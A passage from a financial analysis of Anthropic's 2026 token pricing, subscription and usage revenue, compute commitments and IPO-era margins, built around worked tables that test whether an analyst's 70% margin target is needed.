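Anthropic made other concessions in September. According to AllMind, it cancelled a plan to raise Sonnet 5's price to $3 and $15 on 1 September. It also cut the price of cached input on Fable by 75%, to $0.25. OpenAI halved its prices with the GPT-6 versions of its Sol and Luna models, according to a headline that ran alongside Levytam's report.

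Rolfes's forecast held up better than the reasoning behind it. He expected Anthropic to defend its premium prices and leave the cheap end of the market to others, but by mid-November Anthropic was selling Haiku output for as little as $0.50 per million tokens. The cheapest model in his July comparison, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had cost $4.25. By his own test, the price cuts that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September would have counted as a price war if they had come a month earlier.

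But they don't prove that Anthropic is selling at a loss to win customers. Rolfes himself pointed out that a lower price can come from better efficiency or a subsidy, and that a price list doesn't show which.

### The $600 million reduction in revenue

The filing gives a single estimate, about $600 million, for the revenue lost to lower prices and discounts between the second and third quarters. Sacra attributes all of it to price reductions, but the sentence Nolan quotes from the filing also covers "contractual discounts".

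Lower prices and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by 3.4% from the roughly $17.6 billion it would otherwise have been. Growth in usage and subscriptions added about $6.0 billion over the same period, ten times the amount lost to lower prices and discounts.

The Opus 5.5 price cut can explain only part of the $600 million, because the model was available for just the last nine days of the quarter. At the quarter's average rate, Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion from usage-based customers in nine days. Even if all of them had switched from Opus 5 on the first day, a 20% cut would have cost Anthropic about $260 million. Most of the decrease must have come from earlier price changes, cheaper cached input and negotiated discounts.

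The main effect of the price cut will therefore show up in the fourth quarter. If Opus brings in half of usage-based revenue, which is a guess, a 20% cut would remove about $1.3 billion a quarter, based on third-quarter sales. If customers didn't use Opus more and Anthropic's compute bill stayed the same, the margin after all compute costs would fall from 42% to 37%.

### Usage-based and subscription revenue

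According to Sacra, usage-based payments brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%. For individuals, the Pro plan costs $20 a month, and the Max plans, which allow more use, cost $100 or $200 a month.

When a customer pays by the token, revenue and serving costs rise together, so heavy use does not reduce the margin. A subscriber pays the same fee for any amount of use up to the plan's limit, so each additional request adds to serving costs without adding revenue.

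The table compares the two for Rolfes's reference task. At Opus 5.5 prices, the task costs a usage-based customer 48 cents. It costs Anthropic about 11 cents, assuming $0.40 per million tokens for reading and $7 for writing. (The numbers of tasks are invented.)

| Tasks per month | Cost to Anthropic | Margin on a $20 subscription | Margin when paid by the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2.16 | 89% | 78% |
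| 100 | $10.80 | 46% | 78% |
| 185 | $19.98 | 0% | 78% |
| 300 | $32.40 | −62% | 78% |

A subscription earns Anthropic a higher margin than charging for usage only when the customer uses less than $20 worth of tokens at list price, or about 42 tasks. Anthropic can limit its losses by setting the plan's allowance, and it charges extra for use above that limit.

Subscriptions are only about a fifth of revenue, so they have a limited effect on the overall margin. If their margin fell by 20 points, the company's serving margin would fall by about 4 points. Subscriptions also partly protect the margin from price cuts, since a Pro subscriber still pays $20 when the price of Opus tokens drops.

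Large organisations mostly take on the risk of heavy use themselves. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat per month, plus all usage at the normal token prices. This keeps the margin stable but makes the customer's bill unpredictable. Rolfes told Morningstar that Uber was supposedly shocked by its bill.

Such bills can limit growth. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude. Anthropic responded partly with a product feature that lets customers choose how much effort Opus 5 puts into a task (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle*, 2026). Lower effort reduces Anthropic's costs,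 but it also reduces revenue when the customer pays by usage rather than by subscription.

Rolfes expects subscriptions to disappear and customers to pay for each completed task instead. Anthropic would then have to absorb the cost of failed attempts. If Claude succeeds 90% of the time, it needs an average of 1.11 attempts per completed task, which raises the serving cost from 10.8 cents to 12. At a price of 48 cents, the margin would be 75%. If Claude succeeded 75% of the time, the margin would be 70%.

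### Growing use and falling prices

Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic could withstand falling prices if usage grows faster than the price per token declines. He gave the example of Vercel, which provides tools for building websites and offers Claude to its customers. In July, Vercel's token volume rose 59% while the average price per token fell 13.6%, so spending rose 37%.

He called this the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending on it rises. Vercel's figures fit that idea but don't prove it, because AI use was growing quickly anyway and some of those tokens would have been sold at the old price too.

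Rolfes also did not say whether the figures covered only Claude, so it is unclear how much of the spending went to Anthropic. The list price of Opus did not change in July, so the average price may have fallen because Vercel's customers moved some of their work to cheaper models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. His conclusion that Anthropic would "still capture all of it" does not follow from total spending on a platform.

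Higher revenue doesn't guarantee a higher margin either, because every additional token costs something to produce. Suppose Anthropic's sales changed exactly as Vercel's figures did and the cost per token stayed the same. Revenue would rise by 37% and serving costs by 59%. The table applies this to four starting margins (the calculation is not Rolfes's):

| Margin before | Margin after | Change in gross profit |
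|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | +33% |
| 72% | 68% | +28% |
| 37% | 27% | About zero |
| 20% | 7% | −51% |

The margin falls in every case, but gross profit still rises if the margin started above about 37%. At the 85% serving margin in Anthropic's accounts, the trade is clearly worthwhile. At 20%, the middle of the range Rolfes guessed in June for heavy API customers, the same growth would halve gross profit. To keep its margin unchanged, Anthropic would have to lower its cost per token by 13.6%, the same percentage as the price.

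Cordle objects in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that the Jevons paradox is "a management narrative, not a law." Prices could fall faster than usage grows, and businesses might refuse to pay for agents whose mistakes they have to correct. The first did not happen in the third quarter, when growth outweighed the price reductions by ten to one. But that growth also forced Anthropic to rent expensive short-term compute, a cost that Rolfes leaves out.

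### The case for premium prices

Anthropic can avoid cutting prices if customers believe a more expensive model saves them money. In the July note, Rolfes argued that buyers should compare cost per completed task rather than price per token.

A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Rolfes assumed that each failure costs the customer $17, the price of about ten minutes of an employee's time, which gives this formula:

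Cost per completed task = (token cost per attempt + $17 × (1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*

| Model | Token cost per attempt | Assumed success rate | Cost per completed task, tokens only | Cost including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.60 | 90% | $0.67 | $2.56 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.26 | 88% | $0.30 | $2.62 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | $0.13 | 75% | $0.17 | $5.83 |

On tokens alone, Opus costs about four times as much as Muse Spark. Once failures are included, it costs less than half as much.

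The conclusion does not depend much on the $17. Opus is cheaper than Muse Spark whenever a failure costs more than $2.24 if its success rate is 15 points higher, or more than $7.93 if it is 5 points higher. Rolfes also thought the formula favored cheap models too much, because a model that misinterprets a task will often do so again on the next attempt.

The success rates matter far more, and Rolfes assumed them. Muse Spark would match Opus on cost if it succeeded 87.6% of the time, 2.4 points less often than Opus. If Gemini were as reliable as Opus, it would finish the task for $2.18, well below Opus's cost. For drafting or internal search, where a failure costs almost nothing, the model with the cheapest tokens is the best value.

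Tests of later models support the claim that Opus is unusually capable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Opus 5 led many benchmarks, at a cost per task below Fable 5's but above that of most other models. These results don't show how often cheaper models fail at a company's own work, or what those failures cost.

Rolfes's formula also makes the September price cut look odd. At Opus 5.5 prices, an attempt costs 48 cents and the full cost of a completed task falls from $2.56 to $2.42, so a 20% price cut saves the customer only about 5%. Raising the success rate from 90% to 91% at the old price would save more than 8%. On the same assumptions, Anthropic could have charged $3.55 per attempt, almost six times the list price, before Muse Spark became the better choice.

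If customers decided this way, Anthropic would have had little reason to lower its prices. The cut suggests that many of them look mainly at the token bill or think rival models are nearly as reliable. Anthropic could also be trying to win work that is not worth doing at the old price.

### Cheaper rivals and customers who switch

Google may be the most dangerous competitor on price. It can pay for AI with its advertising income, and it runs its models on its own chips. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2 and $12. However, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026), Google planned to raise the introductory price of its newer Gemini 4 Argon to $4 and $20 on 1 December, the same price as Opus 5.5.

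Open-weight models, which any provider can run, also put pressure on prices. Sacra cites Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code and whose Composer 2.5 model is built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. American providers also sell access to the newer Kimi K3 and promise to keep the data in the United States, which removes one reason for a business to avoid the model.

Some customers have another reason to leave: Anthropic now competes with them. Spellbook, which sells contract review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic introduced Claude for Legal. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advised companies to resist long contracts and consider using several models, which would make it easier to shift spending as Spellbook did.

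Customers respond to model quality as well as price. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to how its models compared in quality with those of OpenAI and others. If that is right, a better model would do more for revenue than another price cut, but it would also require more spending on training.

Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. The figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether individual customers left, and it includes the months before OpenAI's and Anthropic's September price cuts.

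The largest customers can also bargain for lower prices without leaving. The five biggest accounted for 21% of third-quarter revenue, or about $3.6 billion. If they had each received a further 10% discount and used Claude just as much, Anthropic would have lost about $360 million in revenue, and its margin after all compute costs would have been about one point lower.

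## What has Anthropic committed to pay, and when?

Anthropic has committed to pay about $900 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and the buildings and power that compute needs. About half falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported a total of $895.4 billion in the amendment that Anthropic filed on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that the total had risen to $900.9 billion in the next amendment, eight days later.

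| Period | Filed 2 November | Filed 10 November | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7bn | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9bn | $449.3bn | $30bn |
| Total | $895.4bn | $900.9bn | |

The amounts in the second and third rows come from subtraction, and the averages use the later filing. The payments are unlikely to be even within each period. If the yearly bill rose steadily from $71 billion, it would reach about $140 billion in 2030.

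Many of Anthropic's contracts last beyond 2030–32, the end dates Rolfes gave Morningstar. Those years are a fair guess at when the payments will be heaviest. Google's and Microsoft's contracts run to 2033, Amazon's to 2036, and some leases into the 2040s. The Amazon date was already public in June, when the website inter.capital listed the deal as lasting ten years from 2026.

The public total was much smaller then. inter.capital counted about $145 billion, with at least $100 billion for Amazon, up to $45 billion for SpaceX and no figure for Google. In early September, around the time of the interview, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* put the total at more than three times that. Rolfes did not say which total he meant, so his 70% may refer to much smaller commitments than Anthropic has now.

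### The main suppliers

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments Anthropic has committed to make to the three big cloud companies. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the SpaceX terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Length | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Cloud services, minimum spend |
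| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Cloud services, minimum spend |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Cloud services, minimum spend |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Cloud services, 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom and any other equipment lessors | About $172bn (estimate explained below) | Five years for Broadcom | Equipment leases |

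Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon include a "true-up" clause. If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

Several of these contracts have grown quickly. The Microsoft contract was for $30 billion when Anthropic announced it in November 2025, according to AllMind. The minimum in the Google contract rose by almost $7 billion in the week between the first S-1 and the amendment.

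Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX has grown the most. Zinner reports that the monthly fee, originally $1.25 billion, will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither company can cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. After that, either can cancel with 90 days' notice. Seven months at the full rate, from December through June, would cost about $22 billion, so Anthropic could still avoid most of the $120.5 billion. But SpaceX could also cancel, and it owns an Anthropic competitor that may want the chips.

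The Broadcom lease is different because Anthropic can put off paying the rent. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, so $100 of rent grows to about $131 after three years. Notes issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period carry 13% interest.

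Anthropic also leases Google's chips from a company set up to buy them. That company has borrowed about $35 billion, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Among the smaller suppliers, Akamai will receive about $11.6 billion over seven years, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). CoreWeave has a contract reported at $6.8 billion, and TeraWulf is leasing Anthropic a site in Kentucky for 20 years. Nscale and Lambda together probably account for about $85 billion, the difference between the $475 billion of cloud purchases and the $389.9 billion for the four largest suppliers in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

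### Why the published totals differ

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475bn | Kahn, October | Cloud services from the main suppliers |
| $517bn | The Information, September | Compute deals signed in 11 months |
| $630bn | Tully, October | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| $671.5bn | AIStockWire, November | Signed compute contracts, without data-centre leases |
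| Up to $750bn | Kahn, October | Cloud services and chip leases |
| $900.9bn | EconoTimes, November | All purchases and leases, including recent ones |

Leases account for most of the gap between the lower and higher totals. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) notes that the $900.9 billion includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by 30 September. AIStockWire keeps data-centre leases separate because tenants often resell leased space as cloud services, so adding the two together could count the same money twice.

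The first S-1 left the overall total blank, so journalists calculated their own from the figures it gave. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by the end of June, plus about $245 billion from agreements that Anthropic signed or amended later. These add up to $832 billion, but that total is unreliable because the categories overlap.

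Some totals also mix minimums with maximums. SpaceX's $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic would pay, while Google's $121.3 billion is the least.

The $900.9 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under compute agreements with no fixed price. Most of this is probably for Google chips due between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic had estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion. Including these agreements would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

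Anthropic will also need chips for the buildings it has leased. Its strategy, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, is to secure data-centre space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. At that share, a $20 billion building would need about $80 billion of equipment, which Anthropic may not have committed to buying yet.

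### How much can Anthropic cancel?

Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. AIStockWire has almost the same amount and classes another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Google, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for $269.4 billion of the non-cancellable amount in the October filing. The other $172 billion or so is probably equipment leases, and the estimate in the supplier table is based on that.

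The $441 billion is 49% of the larger total of $900.9 billion, so the 70% does not apply to that total. Some of the rest is also mandatory, because Tully's seven contracts do not include many of the leases.

In the November filing, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to agreements that Anthropic or a supplier can already end, or that depend on conditions nobody has met yet. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) lists suppliers finding financing, sites and regulatory approval among these conditions. Subtracting that amount leaves $681.6 billion, or 76% of the total.

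Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional commitments falls due in the first 12 months, so Anthropic can do little to reduce its near-term bill. This also suggests that the $213.8 billion leaves out much of the SpaceX contract. Anthropic could be out of that contract by July 2027, and July to September alone would cost $9.3 billion at the full rate. If so, either the $681.6 billion includes SpaceX payments that Anthropic can still avoid, or the overall total never included them.

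Anthropic can leave the three big cloud contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel any part of Microsoft's capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. These terms protect Anthropic from paying for computers that never arrive, but not from paying for delivered computers that it has too few customers to use.

The smaller suppliers may deliver late or not at all. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's commitment to Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue each year. If Nscale could not raise the money to build, Anthropic might avoid the fee but have to rent replacement capacity at short notice, which was expensive in the third quarter.

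Some bills could also exceed the contracted amounts. Certain power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with prices that rise every year and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover.

### When the costs reach the accounts

A commitment affects the margin only when it becomes an expense, and the timing depends on the type of contract.

Anthropic records the cost of a cloud service as the supplier provides the capacity, and usually pays at about the same time. If it uses less than the minimum it committed to, it still has to record the shortfall as a cost, with no revenue to offset it.

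A company starts recording the cost of a lease when the owner makes the building or equipment available. The $451.2 billion of unstarted leases therefore had no effect on the third-quarter margin of 42%. When a lease starts, the margin may fall before it recovers, because Anthropic must record rent on a building even while it waits for the chips.

US accounting rules divide leases into two kinds. They treat an operating lease like rent, with the cost spread evenly over the term. They treat a finance lease more like buying with a loan, so part of each payment counts as the cost of the equipment and the rest counts as interest, which is subtracted after operating profit is calculated.

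If Anthropic buys chips outright, the cash leaves immediately but the expense is spread over the years it expects to use them.

The table uses invented numbers for $100 million of chips that last five years and bring in $60 million of revenue a year.

| Arrangement | Yearly compute expense | Yearly interest | Margin after all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | $30m | None | 50% |
| Operating lease | $26m | None | 57% |
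| Finance lease | $20m | $6m on average | 67% |
| Purchase with cash | $20m | None | 67% |

The chips do the same work in every row. Anthropic saves money by buying the chips instead of using a cloud service because it no longer pays the cloud company's profit. Switching from an operating lease to a finance lease leaves its payments at $26 million a year but raises its gross margin by 10 points, because $6 million of the payment is now counted as interest.

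As Anthropic leases and buys more of its own equipment, its margin after all compute costs could therefore improve by more than its finances do. The Broadcom notes could have a similar effect, because the rent counts as an expense but the 9% interest on unpaid rent probably isn't counted as a compute cost. Paying with notes would also make operating cash flow look stronger until Anthropic has to repay them.

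Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* raised a related concern in June about the company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. That company's lenders reportedly intended to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. An investor who looked only at Anthropic's borrowing would then miss payments that Anthropic is just as obliged to make.

### The money behind the commitments

According to Sean, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion from its lenders. The total of $146.7 billion is about twice the commitments due in the following 12 months, although Anthropic would have to repay any borrowing.

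November's share sale added about $79 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $226 billion. EconoTimes mentioned a separate $26 billion share placement planned alongside the offering.

If Anthropic had no revenue and no other bills, its $226 billion in reserves would cover its commitments until about the start of 2029, assuming payments are spread evenly within each period in the schedule above. The reserves can therefore cover its commitments through a bad year or two, but they are only half of what it owes by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from customers or new investors.

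So far, customers' payments have more than covered the compute they use. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, by Tully's account, and about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, after paying for compute. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would spend about $39 billion a year on compute, but its commitments for the next 12 months total $71 billion.

The surplus is also new. PitchBook said in June that Anthropic had not generated any free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment) over its lifetime, despite having $126.8 billion in total capital by PitchBook's count.

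Two suppliers have promised Anthropic more money. Google will provide up to $20 billion through 2030, and Amazon up to $15 billion, according to Zinner. Amazon will pay in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google can delay some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so those funds may be unavailable when Anthropic needs them most.

If Anthropic has trouble paying, Amazon has a strong reason to give it more time, because Amazon could lose more from Anthropic's collapse than from waiting. In September, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic must pay it under the cloud contract. Landlords and power companies that own no Anthropic shares would have less reason to wait.

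### Why customers can leave and Anthropic cannot

Kahn reports that at the end of June, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. This is less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace, and about 1% of Anthropic's own commitments. Much of the rest of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

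Anthropic may expect more than $10.8 billion of sales, because that figure counts only what customers have promised to spend. A customer who pays by the token may spend $1 million every month for years without promising to do so. Anthropic cannot force that customer to keep spending, while Google can require Anthropic to pay the minimum it committed to.

The two kinds of contract differ because the suppliers have to build something first. A data-centre developer needs a tenant who will commit for many years before a bank will lend it the money. Claude's customers do not need Anthropic to build anything for them, and many cannot predict how much they will use. They can also send the same request to a competitor's model, so they have little reason to make a long-term commitment.

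When costs are fixed, the margin rises and falls with revenue. If third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower and the compute bill the same, the margin after all compute would have been 27% instead of 42%. If revenue had been 20% higher, it would have been 52%. Zinner notes that Anthropic credits its improvement since early 2025 to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already reserved.

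At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would lose customers to competitors if it reserved too little capacity and might not be able to pay if it reserved too much. EconoTimes reports that he said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Taken literally, that leaves about a one-in-ten chance that revenue will fall below the plan.

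Anthropic's commitments and revenue have both grown greatly since he spoke. From the end of 2025 to the end of June 2026, purchase commitments grew to 4.9 times their earlier level, leases that had not yet started to 6.4 times, and quarterly revenue to 5.7 times. Anthropic was therefore not obviously taking bigger risks relative to its sales. The danger is that if sales fall, it can't reduce most of its commitments to match. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it expects its revenue growth rate to decline over time.

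Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. At a serving margin of 85%, the discount costs Anthropic fairly little. On $100 of sales that cost $15 to serve, a 10% discount would lower the margin to 83% and the gross profit from $85 to $75. Persuading customers to sign is harder, since the token prices they lock in may look expensive a year later.

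## Does Anthropic need a 70% margin to meet its commitments?

Anthropic probably doesn't need a 70% margin to meet its commitments, which are almost entirely for compute. Rolfes's 44% margin is calculated after paying for all of Anthropic's compute, so it leaves 44 cents of each dollar of revenue for staff, marketing, tax and profit. A 70% margin would make Anthropic very profitable and protect it if sales fell, but its ability to meet its commitments depends mainly on revenue growing along with the compute bill.

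### The case for 70%

Rolfes gave Morningstar reasons for the 70% figure, but no calculation. The contracts run for years, and Anthropic also has to keep paying for training runs, including failed ones, and for the staff who build the models. He said Anthropic won't be able to afford the extra compute it needs to expand in markets such as finance and healthcare unless its income keeps growing. Stock-market investors can also buy shares in software companies with much higher margins.

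Rolfes told Morningstar that late data centres would hurt margins as well as growth. Anthropic would have to limit how much customers use Claude, delay new customers or rent scarcer capacity elsewhere. It did rent expensive capacity in the third quarter, although Shao (2026), in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on*, attributes such purchases to demand and research needs that exceed what the company has reserved.

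A rough calculation along these lines does come out near 70%. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 45 cents per dollar of revenue on things other than compute, or 33 cents without the charges for matching employees' donations. Suppose revenue then fell by 30% and every cost stayed the same. For each $100 of earlier revenue, Anthropic would take in $70 and owe $33 to $45 for its other costs, leaving $25 to $37 for compute. To avoid a loss, it would need to have started with a margin of 63% to 75%. (Rolfes did not publish this calculation.)

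However, his list of reasons counts some costs twice. He had already subtracted training compute, including failed runs, to get the 44%. Staff costs do have to come out of what is left, but they were only about 10 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic also doesn't have to save up for next year's expansion, except where it buys chips outright, because it rents most of its capacity and usually pays as suppliers provide it.

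### What Rolfes required in June

In his June note, Rolfes had considered a much lower margin sufficient. He set out these scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Gross margin | Free-cash-flow margin | Revenue in 2030 | Free cash flow in 2030 | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | 15–20% | $150–200bn | $25–40bn | $180–290bn |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350bn | $75–120bn | $550–875bn |
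| Priced in | 40–50% | 30–35% | $345–450bn | $120–135bn | $965bn |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500bn | $160–225bn | $1.15–1.65tn |

The free-cash-flow margin is the share of revenue left as cash after operating costs, tax and capital spending. The "priced in" row shows what Anthropic would have to achieve to be worth the $965 billion at which investors had just valued it.

Rolfes worked backwards from that price. He assumed that shareholders want a 12% annual return and that free cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030. Under those assumptions, $135 billion of free cash flow is worth $135 billion ÷ (0.12 − 0.03), or $1.5 trillion, in 2030, which is about $950 billion four years earlier. He gave the assumptions and the result, but not these steps. He then divided the cash flow by the cash margin to get the revenue.

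He wrote that the valuation "prices a specific path, not a margin threshold". He also thought the money Anthropic raised in May would last through 2028. But in September he told Morningstar that a company with the same 44% margin had to increase it to survive.

The change makes most sense as a response to a higher share price. By September, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a $2 trillion valuation. If the June figures are scaled up to that valuation, Anthropic would need free cash flow of about $250–280 billion in 2030. At a cash margin of 30% to 35%, that would take revenue of $710–930 billion.

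The cash margins in the June scenarios are 10 to 15 points below the gross margins. A gross margin of 70% would therefore mean a cash margin of 55% to 60%, and the required revenue would drop to $415–510 billion, close to the bull case. On this reading, 70% is roughly the margin that would justify a $2 trillion price without an implausible amount of revenue. (This extension of his scenarios is not Rolfes's.)

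The growth in commitments may also have worried him, since the publicly known total had more than tripled since June. Larger commitments require more revenue at any margin, but they don't by themselves raise the margin Anthropic needs.

Rolfes may also have taken the 70% from a forecast that used a different measure. Morningstar's *Which of the 3 Giant AI IPOs Should You Buy?* (2026), an article based on PitchBook's research, shows Anthropic's gross margin rising from minus 94% in 2025 to 40% in 2026 and 77% by 2028. The first two dates seem to be a year late, because Tunguz gives the minus 94% for 2024 and Rolfes's March note gives the 40% for 2025. That 40% almost certainly excludes training costs, so the 77% probably does too. If the 70% came from this forecast, Rolfes was comparing a margin that includes training costs with a target that excludes them, and Anthropic's serving margin had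 already passed the target.

The June scenarios may allow too little for costs. They leave only 10 to 15 cents per dollar of sales for all operating costs, tax and capital spending, but Anthropic's other costs were at least 33 cents in the third quarter, even without the donation charges. If those costs stayed at 33 cents, a 44% margin would leave 11 cents before tax, far short of the 30 to 35 cents of free cash flow that Rolfes expected. His June figures work only if Anthropic's other costs grow much more slowly than its sales.

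After Anthropic published its accounts, Rolfes talked about the size of the commitments instead of a target margin. He told Davis in November that most of the $855 billion he counted was owed under fixed or minimum terms. He said that if investors used Anthropic as a benchmark for other AI developers, either expectations for those companies would fall or the market would decide that Anthropic's valuation "assumed too much".

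### How much revenue do the commitments require?

For a given compute bill, every margin corresponds to one level of revenue:

Revenue = compute bill ÷ (1 − margin after all compute)

According to its 2 November filing, Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 and an average of about $105 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030. The table treats these payments as Anthropic's total compute cost.

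| Margin after all compute | Revenue needed on $69.8bn | Left after compute | Revenue needed on $105bn a year | Left after compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $70bn | Nothing | $105bn | Nothing |
| 44% | $125bn | $55bn | $188bn | $83bn |
| 52% | $145bn | $76bn | $219bn | $114bn |
| 70% | $233bn | $163bn | $351bn | $246bn |

At a margin of 0%, Anthropic's revenue just pays for its $69.8 billion of compute. At 44%, it has $55 billion left before other costs, and at 70%, it has $163 billion. For comparison, Microsoft's operating profit in its latest fiscal year was $155 billion.

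The table also shows why "raise the margin to 70%" is an odd way to describe the task. If the bill is fixed, Anthropic can raise its margin only by earning more from the same capacity, and going from 44% to 70% would take 87% more revenue.

Anthropic has to pay for more than compute, so its break-even margin is above 0%. At the third quarter's level of spending, it needed a margin of 45% to avoid an operating loss, and its actual margin was 42%. The break-even margin falls to 33% without the donation charges, and to 27% if share-based pay, which uses no cash, is also left out.

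The cash figures also suggest that Anthropic can survive on a margin of about 44%. Its margin over the first nine months of 2026 was 43%, and its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash after compute costs. Tully puts free cash flow for the first half at about $3.45 billion. In June, Rolfes said he would turn against the shares if Anthropic delayed positive free cash flow beyond 2029.

The revenue is less certain. To reach $125 billion over the 12 months to September 2027, Anthropic's sales would have to average more than 50% above November's run rate of $81 billion. Cape Fear Advisors estimates next year's revenue at between $82 billion, if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and $193 billion, if revenue grows at the slowest of eight rates it measured from the filing. With a bill of $69.8 billion, those revenues would give margins of 15% and 64%, though the periods may not match exactly.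 Even the higher estimate is well short of the $233 billion needed for a 70% margin.

Euronext's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* reports a forecast that doesn't allow for a 70% margin either. If revenue were $195 billion, compute could cost no more than $58.5 billion, which is less than Anthropic has already agreed to pay in the coming 12 months. Rolfes, who asked for 70%, mentioned the same forecast in his interview. If he meant a margin after all compute, Anthropic's revenue would have to far exceed the forecast to reach it.

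A 70% margin looks more attainable by 2030. Anthropic's bill for the capacity it has already reserved could be around $140 billion that year if payments rise steadily. If it signed no more capacity contracts, its margin would be 59% to 69% on the $345–450 billion of revenue that Rolfes said in June it would need. It could therefore get close to 70% by earning more from the capacity it has already reserved.

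But Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts. Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has committed to buy, and the commitments leave out some agreements without a fixed price. If the bill for the year to September 2027 came to 25% more than the commitments, Anthropic would need $156 billion of revenue at a 44% margin, instead of $125 billion.

Payments due in a year also differ from that year's compute expense, so the revenue figures are a test of whether Anthropic can pay its bills but only a rough guide to the margins it will report.

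### What happens if revenue falls?

Kahn warned that the commitments could put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margin if customer demand slowed. If revenue reached $125 billion and then fell by 30%, to $87 billion, while the compute bill stayed at $69.8 billion, the margin would drop from 44% to 20%. The amount left after compute would fall from $55 billion to $17 billion.

| Fall in revenue | Margin, starting from 44% | Margin, starting from 70% |
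|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 67% |
| 20% | 30% | 63% |
| 30% | 20% | 57% |
| 44% | 0% | 46% |
| 60% | −40% | 25% |

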